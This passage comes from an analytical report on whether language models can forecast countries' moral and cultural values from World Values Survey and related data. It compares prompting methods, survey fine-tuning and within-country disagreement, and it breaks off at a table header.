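| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
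| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

With the three newest models, naming the country helped for 71% to 81% of countries. In one of the best cases, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the average remaining distance was 1.57, about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay.

For the other countries, the prompt either made no difference or moved the model's answers farther from the country's. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also rose by about two points. The model's default was already very close to these countries, so nearly any change would have increased the distance, but that doesn't explain why the increase was so large. GPT-4o's answers for Finland must have moved by at least 2.43 − 0.20 =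 2.23 points, when hardly any movement was needed. Perhaps the prompt led the model to exaggerate whatever distinguishes Finns from people in general. Taiwan is a different case, because the default was already 2.40 away and the prompt increased the distance to 3.94.

The success rate of 71% to 81% is also hard to judge without a baseline. The models' default answers lie towards the self-expression side of the map, a long way from most countries. An instruction that moved them towards the middle would bring them closer to most countries, even if the shift had nothing to do with the country named. A fairer test would compare the country-prompted answers with a forecast that places every country at the centre of the map. GPT-4o would surely beat that forecast on Jordan, but might not on average.

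### Four ways of mentioning a country

Tao and colleagues used only persona prompts. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a persona prompt with the alternatives, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and four newer models. The comparison covered 13 language-country pairs: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; and one pair each for Russia and China.

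The plain prompt gave only the question, in the local language. The second version added "I am from Jordan" before the same question, which tells the model where the user is from. The persona version was "Answer as if you are from Jordan", and the forecast version was "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The study collected 21,008 replies, one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model.

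The alignment gain is the researchers' directional alignment, or how much closer to the survey the model comes than with a plain English question.

For GPT-5.4, the persona prompt reduced the distance by about a tenth, from 0.344 to 0.313, while the forecast prompt reduced it by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

| Model | Gain, local language only | Gain, user's country | Gain, persona | Gain, forecast | Distance left after forecast |
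|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

The forecast prompt worked best for three of the four models. It did better than the persona prompt in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude, it did better in only seven, and all three ways of mentioning the country produced almost the same gain.

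Claude's forecasts differed from its plain English answers by 0.209 on average, compared with 0.150 when the user only mentioned a country. The additional changes didn't bring the forecasts any closer to the survey results.

Claude also looks worse in this comparison than it should, because its default answers were already the closest to the survey and had less room to improve. After the forecast prompt, Claude and Gemini were almost the same distance from the survey, at 0.293 and 0.291, although Gemini's gain was four times as large. The remaining distance is a better guide for choosing a model to forecast opinion. It was smallest for GPT-5.4 and similar for the other three.

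Refusals also make Gemini's result harder to interpret. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79.0% of questions under the forecast prompt, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4. Most of its refusals were in Arabic, with fewer in Russian and Hindi. If Gemini tended to refuse the most sensitive questions, its average gain is weak evidence of how well it predicts the moral judgments that differ most between countries.

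### Which topics and countries gain

The forecast prompt helped most on questions about religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen each gained 0.187. GPT-5.4 gained 0.111 on questions about work and economic fairness. It gained 0.076 on morality and worldview, the category closest to this report's subject, which was about the same as its average gain overall. Qwen got slightly worse on democracy and on trust in institutions.

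The individual questions with the biggest improvements included those about belief in God, the importance of God and the choice between freedom and security. Results for questions about fair elections and holding corrupt officials to account improved little or got worse. GPT-5.4 put the countries in broadly the right order on religiosity, with the Arab countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it. It greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India and failed to predict the unusually high level in China.

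Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models do better where differences between countries are easy to see from outside. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about using models to predict moral codes, because moral differences can be harder to see. A person could learn from a newspaper that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians, but would need to know both countries better to predict how much more Jordanians object to bribery.

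The gains also depended on how far a country was from the default. Jordan had the largest forecast gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Gains for Britain, Canada and the United States were small at best, and Qwen's forecasts for all three were worse than its plain English answers. About 40% of its answers for these countries got worse, and only about a quarter improved. This resembles what happened to Finland on the cultural map. A country prompt helps most when the default is badly wrong, and the model seems to have trouble making small corrections when the default is already close.

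Three smaller models built for particular languages did no better. Jais, an Arabic model, had an average forecast gain of −0.022 for the three Arab countries, while the four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. The Hindi model Airavata roughly matched Claude on India, at 0.031, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini gained about three times as much. The three smaller models have around eight billion parameters each, so their size may matter more than the source of their training text.

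### Why forecasting might beat role-play

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a model given the persona prompt still gives something like its own answer, adjusted for a country, while a model given the forecast prompt predicts somebody else's answer. In line with this, all four models moved farther from their default answers when forecasting than when playing a person.

Safety training is another possible explanation for the difference between the two prompts, but the refusal rates don't support it as the main one. Developers discourage chatbots from expressing harsh opinions, so a model might refuse to condemn homosexuality in the first person but still predict that Jordanians condemn it. That would lead to more refusals under the persona prompt. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude gave usable answers about equally often under both prompts, and Gemini did so less often when forecasting (79.0%)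 than when role-playing (86.1%). Safety training could still soften the answers that models give in character.

The scoring may account for some of the difference. Suppose 70% of a country's people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. A forecaster who names the most common answer always says yes, and her total variation distance from the survey is 0.3. An actor who plays a different citizen each time says yes in 70% of performances, at a distance of 0.3, and no in the other 30%, at a distance of 0.7. The actor's average distance is

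0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A model that varies its answers in character to reflect disagreement within a country gets a worse score than one that forecasts the country's answer, even if both know the country equally well. We can't tell from the study how much this matters, because it collected only one reply per question. It would matter very little if the models gave the same answer in character nearly every time.

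The forecast prompt also has a flaw that probably made the forecasts less accurate. Every prompt in the study ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view". After a question about what a Jordanian would say, this directs the model back to its own view. It would be easy to test the prompt without that phrase, and the advantage of forecasting might then be larger.

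### Personas and stereotypes

Models told to answer as a person from a particular country sometimes produce a caricature. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models to answer survey questions from various national perspectives. When a question mentioned an ideal job, Gemini's answer as a Dutch person described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with a stop for craft beer. Several of Llama's answers as a Russian began with "Comrade".

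These details came out only because the models wrote more than the number they had been told to give, so a study that records just the number would miss them. Wedgwood and colleagues note that Durmus and colleagues had already found stereotyped justifications in answers to cross-national prompts. They also note other researchers' warnings that simulated participants can misrepresent the groups they stand for and make their members seem too alike.

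A stereotype can even improve a model's score. A model that represents Jordanians only as devout and traditional will do well on questions about the importance of God, but the stereotype will help little with questions about trust in the courts or the exceptions Jordanians allow to their own rules. The gains in the previous study, which were strong on religion and weak on institutions, are roughly what we would expect from such a model. They would also fit a model that had learned a lot about religion in each country and little about politics.

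Researchers have tried to get better portrayals by changing how they describe the person. Tao and colleagues found no systematic effect of wording, but their ten versions were all near-synonyms of "average human being". Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review several studies that varied the description more. Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion surveys and gave models a person's demographic group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short written biography and as an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. The models' answers generally moved only a little closer to the group's opinions. Beck and colleagues tested 17 models and found that adding demographic details could change up to 80% of a model's predictions but did not reliably improve them. The effect varied with the model, the task and the phrasing.

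AlKhamissi and colleagues were more successful. They compared four models with WVS respondents from Egypt and the United States, using personas that specified region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They also proposed "anthropological prompting", which is meant to bring an anthropologist's reasoning into the prompt. According to the review, this method improved alignment with people from under-represented backgrounds and made the models' accuracy more even across social classes and levels of education. All four models still matched the Americans better than the Egyptians. The study covered only two countries, so it doesn't show whether the method helps a model distinguish Egyptians' views from Jordanians'.

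Personas have one practical benefit, because models given no perspective to adopt switch between answering as people and answering as software. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter with the explanation that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn left prompts without a perspective out of their main analysis and had the models answer at least "from the perspective of a human".

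### Does the language of the prompt help?

In the studies described above, prompting in local languages slightly improved forecasts of everyday norms but did not remove the errors about moral values outside the West. This matters because people in Turkey, for example, mostly write to chatbots in Turkish without saying where they live, so the language may be the model's only clue to their values.

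Bulté and Rigouts Terryn separated the effect of language from the effect of naming the country. They chose 11 countries with one language each, and 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS. Native speakers checked the translations. Each of the ten models answered every version 12 times, giving 332,640 replies in total. The table shows correlations across countries, averaged over the models and over Hofstede's six dimensions or 23 of the WVS questions.

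| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, person from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, person from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Models predicted the differences between countries best when the prompt named the country in English, and adding the local language made the predictions worse. The averages for all ten models follow this order. This was so even though the local-language prompts used the wording that respondents had heard, which sometimes differs from the English. The Arabic questionnaire, for example, turns "casual sex" into sex outside a formal or marital relationship.

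Changing the prompt's language changed the answers about as much as naming the country did, but most of the variation from language had little to do with differences between the populations. DeepSeek, for example, rated religion as less important when prompted in Arabic than when prompted in Chinese, although Egyptians rate it as more important than Chinese people do.

The within-country results are less clear. Over the 23 WVS questions, the models' answers correlated with those of the target country at 0.47 when only the prompt's language indicated the country, 0.55 when the prompt named the country in English, and 0.57 when it did both. In every condition, the models matched Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States much better than the other seven countries. When they answered in English as a person from the target country, for example, the correlation was 0.92 for the Netherlands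 and 0.20 for India.

Among the English prompts, the same Arab persona best matched respondents in all seven countries outside the favoured group. Its answers correlated with those of Indian respondents at 0.57, far better than the answers the models gave as Indians. It also matched respondents in Brazil, China, Iran, Russia and Turkey better than the personas for those countries did.

The most likely explanation is that naming an Arab person moved the models farthest from their default answers, and that these countries are all unlike that default. If so, a higher correlation after a country prompt doesn't show that the model has learned what people in that country think. Researchers could check by scoring each persona against other countries as well as its own, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did, but few of the country-prompt studies described here do this.

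The models' answers to the country prompts also differed too little between countries on moral questions. In the survey, the spread between the 11 countries divided by the average rating was 0.59 for homosexuality and 0.45 for abortion. In the models' answers to the English country prompts, it was 0.29 and 0.18. Part of the shortfall for homosexuality comes from the models' high average ratings, because dividing the same spread by a higher average gives a smaller figure.

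Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, varied only the language of the prompt and asked only moral questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 items on whether acts are justifiable, in the languages that interviewers used in each country, without naming any country. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each language.

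The answers differed considerably between languages, but the differences did not follow language families. The answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's answers than in the survey, while differences within each group were the same or slightly larger.

The effect depended on the subject. In almost every language, GPT-4o-mini condemned dishonest acts such as fare-dodging and bribery more strongly than people do. On abortion, divorce and similar questions, its answers clustered around the values of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do, and were often near the middle of the scale.

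The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the errors on abortion and divorce. In one place it describes the model as stricter than people outside the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere it says that WEIRD populations accept these acts more and that the model's answers cluster around their views, which would make the model more lenient than people in the other countries. The second account seems more likely because it fits the rest of the analysis.

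The method must also produce some of the convergence. Interviewers used English for 86% of respondents in Kenya and 81% in Singapore, so the model's scores for both countries are mostly the answers it gave for Britain. Argentina and Mexico have identical scores because interviewers in both used only Spanish, and Spain's scores are nearly the same. The result still describes what users receive, since a Kenyan who writes in English without mentioning Kenya gives the model no better information than the study did. But it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of Kenyan morality.

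Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can communicate in a language without adequately representing the culture. The evidence from these two studies supports them. Someone who wants an answer that reflects Turkish moral views should mention Turkey and, judging by these ten models, might do better to ask in English.

### Prompts written by optimisation

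All the prompts so far were written by hand, and there may be a better one nobody has thought of. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, searched for one automatically. They tested five openly available models, using the same ten questions and cultural map as Tao and colleagues.

The search uses a second language model to propose instructions. A program tries each proposal on a set of training countries, measures the average distance on the map, keeps the instructions that work best and generates more. The researchers tuned the prompts on 80% of the countries and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this five times so that each country was in the test set once. The table shows results for MIPROv2, the optimiser that did best overall, with a large model proposing the instructions. The hand-written prompt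 was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.350 |
| Llama 4 | 2.819 | 2.006 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 1.499 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.369 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.364 |

Optimised prompts did better than the hand-written prompt for four of the five models, and much better for Llama 4. None did better for Llama 3.3, which had the best result with the hand-written prompt. When a model with only one billion parameters wrote the candidate prompts, the optimised prompts did worse than the hand-written one for Gemma and GPT-OSS 20B.

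These gains carried over to countries that the optimiser had not seen, although many of those countries had close neighbours in the training set. The gains may not carry over to new questions, because tuning and testing used the same ten. Suppose a model tends to report too little national pride and too much trust in strangers when it answers as someone from most countries. An instruction that corrected those two errors would reduce the distance for nearly every country, but would not help predict opinions of bribery.

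The closest evidence on whether tuned prompts work on new questions is discouraging. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used MIPROv2 to tune a prompt meant to match a model's replies to a target profile of ten broad values. The researchers tuned it on 25 examples and tested it on 25 others. The original, hand-written prompt did better on the new examples, with an average F1 score of 0.43 against 0.38 and a slightly smaller distance from the target. This is weak evidence about forecasts of national opinion, because the test was small and involved no countries. Eren and colleagues could test this directly by tuning on some of the ten survey items and testing on the others, or by trying their finished prompts on the WVS's 19 acts.

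## Training models on a community's survey answers

Unlike prompting, even with prompts found by an automatic search, training changes the model's parameters. Researchers train the model to reproduce real answers from a population, then test how far the improvement extends. This can help show whether poor forecasts come from missing information or from a failure to use it.

How much a test shows about a trained model depends largely on which data researchers hold back from training. A model that predicts new respondents' answers to the same questions fits the survey well, but it may have learned nothing else. Predicting answers from new countries or to new questions is harder. The most relevant test for moral codes uses new moral questions, because someone who has learned what Nigerians think of bribery and divorce should also have some idea what they think of suicide.

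### How a survey becomes training data

Each training example pairs a prompt with a target. The prompt names a country, sometimes adds details such as age and education, and gives a survey question with its options. The target can be one respondent's answer, the most common answer in a group, or the share of the population choosing each option.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, train on the shares. One of their examples asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics, and the target is 15% "very interested", 29% "somewhat", 28% "not very" and 28% "not at all". Before writing its answer, the model assigns a probability to each option's letter. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's shares, p, and the model's probabilities, q:

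divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

This is 0 when the two match. It grows without limit as the model's probability for an option people choose approaches zero, so the model can't do well by giving probability only to the most common answer.

Training a model on a group's most common answer removes the group's disagreement from the training data. If 55% of the group choose 1 on a ten-point scale, the target is 1, and the model does best by giving 1 a probability of 100%. Training on individual respondents' answers preserves the disagreement, but researchers lose it again if they always take the model's most probable answer.

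Training with rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Ziaei rewarded a small Qwen model according to how common its answer was among respondents in the same country. The model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer, so this reward does not teach it the distribution of answers. The spread of its answers fell from 73% of the respondents' spread to 21%.

### New respondents, same questions

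In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on the answers of 20 World Values Survey (WVS) respondents from each of 14 countries. They tested the models on 80 other respondents per country, using the same 31 questions. All six models' answers moved closer to people's, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

The researchers also measured how much each model's answers differed between personas from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. The lowest score came from a version of Gemma 2 trained without American or Australian respondents. It matched people's answers slightly better than before training, but gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander.

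The human figure of 37.9 is too high a target for a forecaster, because it includes disagreement also found between people in the same country. But a score of 0.5 leaves almost no room for differences between countries. The models improved mainly by finding popular answers. On the question of how often people attend religious services, for example, the trained models mostly chose the option that 39% of people choose.

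### New questions, same countries

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *ACE-Align*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the WVS and, for 11 of their 14 countries, tested it on the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks different questions about subjects such as work, family and health. The three African countries had no comparable ISSP data, so for those they tested the model on a held-back fifth of the WVS data.

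Their personas combine a country with sex, education, marital status and urban or rural residence. Training has two stages. The model first learns each persona's most common answer. Then the researchers change one detail at a time and train the model to change its answers as much as the survey answers change:

mismatch = Σ |ΔF(model) − ΔF(survey)| / K

Here K is the number of options, and ΔF is the change in the share of answers at or below a given option. Suppose 40% of a group of urban Egyptian women say an act is never justifiable, compared with 55% of otherwise similar rural women. The model should then raise its probability for that answer by 15 points when the prompt changes from urban to rural. This comparison doesn't determine the overall level of the answers, so the first stage is needed.

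The score is 100 for a perfect match and falls as the normalised Wasserstein distance increases. For personas with one detail besides the country, training raised the average score from 81.3 to 85.9. On the ISSP, the gap between richer and poorer countries shrank from about 2.5 points to 0.9, averaged over all levels of detail.

The researchers also tested the 11 non-African countries on held-back WVS data. Training removed about 41% of the model's distance from people's answers on the WVS, but only 22% on the ISSP, so the model lost roughly half of the benefit when the questions came from another survey.

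The choice of training target seems to matter more than the second stage. Training only on the most common answers left the model slightly worse than it started, at 80.3. Cao and colleagues' method, which trains on the full distribution of answers, reached 84.5. ACE-Align scored 1.4 points higher than that, but the difference is too small to rule out chance after correction for the number of comparisons.

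All 14 countries were in the training data, and most ISSP questions aren't about right and wrong. The study is good evidence of transfer to new survey questions, but little of that evidence concerns moral questions.

### New countries and new topics

Cao and colleagues tested models on countries and topics left out of training. They trained on answers to 150 WVS questions from 46 countries, then tested on eight African countries, 11 countries with middling national incomes (Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups), and questions about politics. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with another chosen at random. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

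| Test | Before training | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

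Training improved predictions in every test, and it helped more with new countries than with new questions. When the prompt named the wrong country, about three quarters of the gain remained on familiar questions and 84% to 90% on new ones. The model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over a set of options. Naming the right country improved predictions on new questions by only 0.02 to 0.03.

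Cao and colleagues interpret the control more favourably. They report that naming the wrong country lowered the trained models' scores by 16.7% on average, but the scores they list for their seven models show drops of 1.9% to 4.5%. Shuffling the order of the answer options lowered scores at least as much as naming the wrong country did, from 0.881 to 0.820 in the first test in the table.

The researchers used the average answers of the training countries as a baseline that ignores which country is being predicted. Its reported score for the African countries is only 0.509, which is hard to believe because the trained model scored 0.826 with the wrong country named, when it could hardly have had more information than an average provides. They may have calculated or scored this baseline incorrectly.

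They also tested the trained models on questions from Pew's surveys. In ten countries from the training set, Llama picked the country's most common answer 56% of the time after training, up from 47%. In the middle-income countries, the rate rose from 45% to 57%. The test had no wrong-country control, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from country-specific information.

Cao and colleagues used the WVS questions on religion and ethics, which include the 19 acts, only to check their models during development, and they report no test scores for those questions. So although their study has the best design for measuring transfer, it doesn't show whether a model can transfer what it has learned to moral questions.

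### Unseen moral questions

Ziaei's experiment comes closest to filling this gap. The models were trained on answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, including one on divorce, and then tested on six others, including whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. The training and test answers came from respondents in the same 12 countries, so only the questions were new.

The best model was Tulu 3 70B, a version of Llama that the Allen Institute for AI had already trained as an assistant. After survey training, it matched respondents' exact answers 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7%. Always choosing each question's most common answer worldwide would have been right 52.6% of the time, and choosing the most common answer in each country 63.2% of the time, though that second rule has the advantage of using the test answers.

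Training a small Qwen model on answers about divorce raised its accuracy on homosexuality from 9.9% to 60.6%. Many respondents choose 1, so much of that gain could have come from learning to answer 1 more often rather than from transferring what it learned about divorce. The persona descriptions also leaked some information about the answers, because they included a summary of each respondent's values that the WVS calculates partly from their answers on homosexuality and divorce. This leak probably had little effect, since adding the summary to a forecast based on each country's most common answer raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

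On wife-beating, the trained Tulu model predicted "never justifiable", or 1 on the ten-point scale, for all 1,544 respondents. It was right 79% of the time, exactly as often as GPT-4o, which had no survey training and gave equally uniform answers. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44, so many Kenyans chose a higher number. But 1 could still be the most common answer in every country, so a model that had learned Kenyan views well might also predict 1 each time. This test can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned nothing about Kenya. The trained Qwen models varied their answers, but they were right only 58% to 63% of the time.

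Survey training also reduced the variety of Tulu's answers, especially outside WEIRD countries. The spread of its answers fell from 86% to 76% of the respondents' spread in WEIRD countries, and from 49% to 33% elsewhere. Some narrowing is reasonable when a model must give one best guess per person. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser given the same descriptions of people would keep about 31% of the respondents' spread on average. The trained model kept only 11% for Nigeria.

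Ziaei cites an American study with a similar result. Kim and Lee trained a model on the General Social Survey. The model predicted people's opinions well for years when the survey skipped a question it had asked in other years, but less well for questions the survey had never asked.

### A few answers in the prompt

Researchers can also put some of a population's answers in the prompt instead of training the model on them. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this with eight models and 144 WVS questions. They asked each model what percentage of a country's population would choose each option. In one version, the prompt included five real answer distributions from that country. The scores are averages over the models, and 1 is a perfect match.

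| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| English, persona | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| English, persona and five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Local language, persona and five real distributions | 0.877 | 0.890 |

In English, the five distributions improved scores for China but not for Germany. They raised the score of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, by 0.004 for China and lowered it by 0.015 for Germany. Switching to the local language improved the average score for both countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found otherwise, but they measured how well models predict differences between countries, while these scores measure closeness to one country at a time.

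Liu and colleagues also provide a kind of baseline that most of this research lacks. For most countries, the average of all the countries' answers was closer to the country's own answers than DeepSeek-R1's default answers were. Training could therefore improve most of a model's scores just by moving it towards that international average.

### Better for Americans, worse for Chinese people

Training a model for one population can make it worse for another, as Ramezani and Xu found when their fine-tuning reduced accuracy on English speakers' norms. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) measures such losses in Gemma 3 12B from the United States, Bielik 11B from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China, using one WVS question on how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10.

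They created 63 personas by combining country (China, the United States or Slovakia), sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland because wave 7 has no Polish data. They asked each model the question 100 times per persona and measured the normalised Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of matching respondents. Qwen did worst on China, its developer's home country, with an average distance of 0.436. It usually answered 7 or 8, while 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

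The researchers then picked the five personas that Bielik matched worst, all American, and the five that Qwen matched worst, all Chinese. They trained each model on those groups' most common answers to questions that were not about religion. This took about 1,200 examples for Bielik and 1,000 for Qwen, and less than 15 minutes per model. They did not train Gemma. The table shows the average change in distance on the God question, where a negative number is an improvement.

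| Personas tested | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −0.058 | +0.082 |
| Other American personas | +0.008 | −0.047 |
| Other Chinese personas | +0.077 | +0.085 |
| Slovak personas | −0.032 | −0.001 |

All five of Bielik's target personas improved, and their average distance fell from 0.342 to 0.284. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned something about these Americans from their other answers and applied it to religion. However, the other 12 American personas didn't improve on average. Six got better and six got worse, which is odd if the model learned about Americans.

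A simpler explanation is that training made Bielik give higher numbers for everyone. That would improve its predictions for Slovaks and for the religious Americans whose answers it had most underestimated, and worsen them for Chinese people. Higher answers would also explain why Qwen got better at predicting Americans and worse at predicting the Chinese people it was trained on. According to the paper's discussion, Qwen's training pushed its answers down, towards Chinese secularism, but they go up in the example the paper plots. Perhaps the most common answers to other ten-point questions are high in both countries, and both models learned to give high answers.

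Averaged over the 58 personas not used in training, Bielik's distance rose by only 0.019, which could be chance. But it rose sharply for older Chinese people. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, it more than tripled, to 0.439. The five personas with the largest distances were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards.

Retraining Bielik on Chinese answers would be an easy way to test the simpler explanation. If its answers about God still went up, the improvement for Americans would have little to do with learning about Americans.

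## Disagreement within a country

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* divides each country into smaller groups. This revealed a drop in the accuracy of Bielik's predictions for older Chinese people that a single score for China would have hidden.

A country's average rating can hide large disagreements among its people. Suppose half the people in one country rate an act 1 ("never justifiable") and the other half rate it 10 ("always justifiable"), while in a second country half rate it 5 and half rate it 6. Both averages are 5.5. A model that predicts 5.5 for both countries matches the averages exactly, but in the first country its prediction is 4.5 points away from every person's rating.

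Comparing whole distributions shows the difference between the two countries. A model that always gives the same answer can have a normalised Wasserstein distance as low as 0.06 in the second country, but in the first its distance is 0.5 whichever answer it gives.

Prediction also depends on who disagrees with whom. If the two halves of the first country belong to different religions, a model with this information could predict each person's answer from their religion. If the same split appears within every congregation and family, specifying a person's religion doesn't improve the prediction, and the best possible forecast is an even split.

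### Communities smaller and larger than countries

*Common to Whom?* (2026) compares everyday cultural knowledge in five regions of India, across eight areas of life, and concludes that this knowledge is regional rather than national. The regions are also imperfect groupings, because residents agreed with one another more in some regions than in others, and the five-way division leaves out caste, religion and differences between towns and villages.

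Other communities extend across borders. LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders* describes an analysis of World Values Survey (WVS) answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a world religion were more alike culturally than people who didn't, both within a country and between countries. The cultural distance between believers and non-religious people was small for Christians, Jews and Buddhists and large for Hindus and Druze. The analysis covers cultural traits in general, so it doesn't show how closely people who share a religion agree on a specific issue such as divorce. But a test that groups people only by country can't detect these communities.

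### How much does country explain?

Social scientists disagree about how much a person's country shapes their values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises the dispute. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues defend treating the nation as a cultural unit, arguing that it influences values more than demographic differences or a shared religion do.

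Wightman and colleagues, who work at Ghent University, asked the same question about people's agreement with language models. They used the answers of 50,116 people to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, in English and without naming a country. The results therefore concern default answers, not forecasts. For each person and question, they calculated

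alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's most common answer| / number of options

and averaged this over the questions that all ten models answered. The table shows how far apart some groups' average scores were.

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
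| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row, the models were closer to the first group. They were also closer to people who had more education, worked in white-collar jobs or were less religious. The youngest and oldest generations had slightly lower scores on average, but this varied by model. The gap between countries is the largest, partly because Sweden and Bulgaria are the two extremes of 30 countries, while there are only two sexes to compare.

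A fairer comparison is how much of the variation in individual scores each factor explains. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8%, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Combined with country, they explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. More than half of the variation was therefore between people who were alike on all these measures, though some of it must come from careless or inconsistent answers.

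Wightman and colleagues found that the differences between countries hardly changed when they reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same social mix. This suggests that Sweden doesn't score higher than Bulgaria only because it has more graduates and fewer religious people. The effects of education, income and other social characteristics also seemed to be much the same across Europe, since allowing them to vary by country improved the predictions only moderately.

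Country explained a much smaller share for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium on 21 questions about abstract values. Each question describes a person, such as one who values tradition, and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader questions reflect a country's politics and media. Hardly any of the survey's questions ask whether an act is right or wrong, so it is unclear which of the two patterns moral judgments would follow.

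These percentages describe how much people's agreement with a model varies, which is different from how much their opinions vary. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 both get an agreement score of 1 − 3/11, or 0.73, so two groups with opposite views could have the same score.

A model can also score well on this measure by choosing the middle of the scale, even when few people gave that answer, because a middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle, and they had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The researchers found that people's tendency to give extreme answers doesn't explain the main results, but they say it may have influenced the patterns for these two models.

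European countries also resemble one another more than countries chosen from the whole world would. In a worldwide sample, country would probably explain more.

### When a norm conflicts with a preference

People in the same country can also agree on what the local custom is but disagree about whether they have to follow it. *Whose Norms?* introduces a test of this called PACT. Each test item pairs a custom, taken from NormAd's etiquette stories or a collection based on Wikipedia, with a plausible personal preference that GPT-4o invented to conflict with it. For example, the custom at a meal in India is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot. A person or a model then chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference.

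Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged 63 of these scenarios, with each person judging seven. For each scenario, they answered one question about what they would do themselves and another about what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second question is a useful addition because the WVS and Pew ask only about respondents' own views.

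Agreement here means the share of participants who chose the more common option.

| Where the scenario takes place | Would follow the custom themselves | Think following it is appropriate | Agreement |
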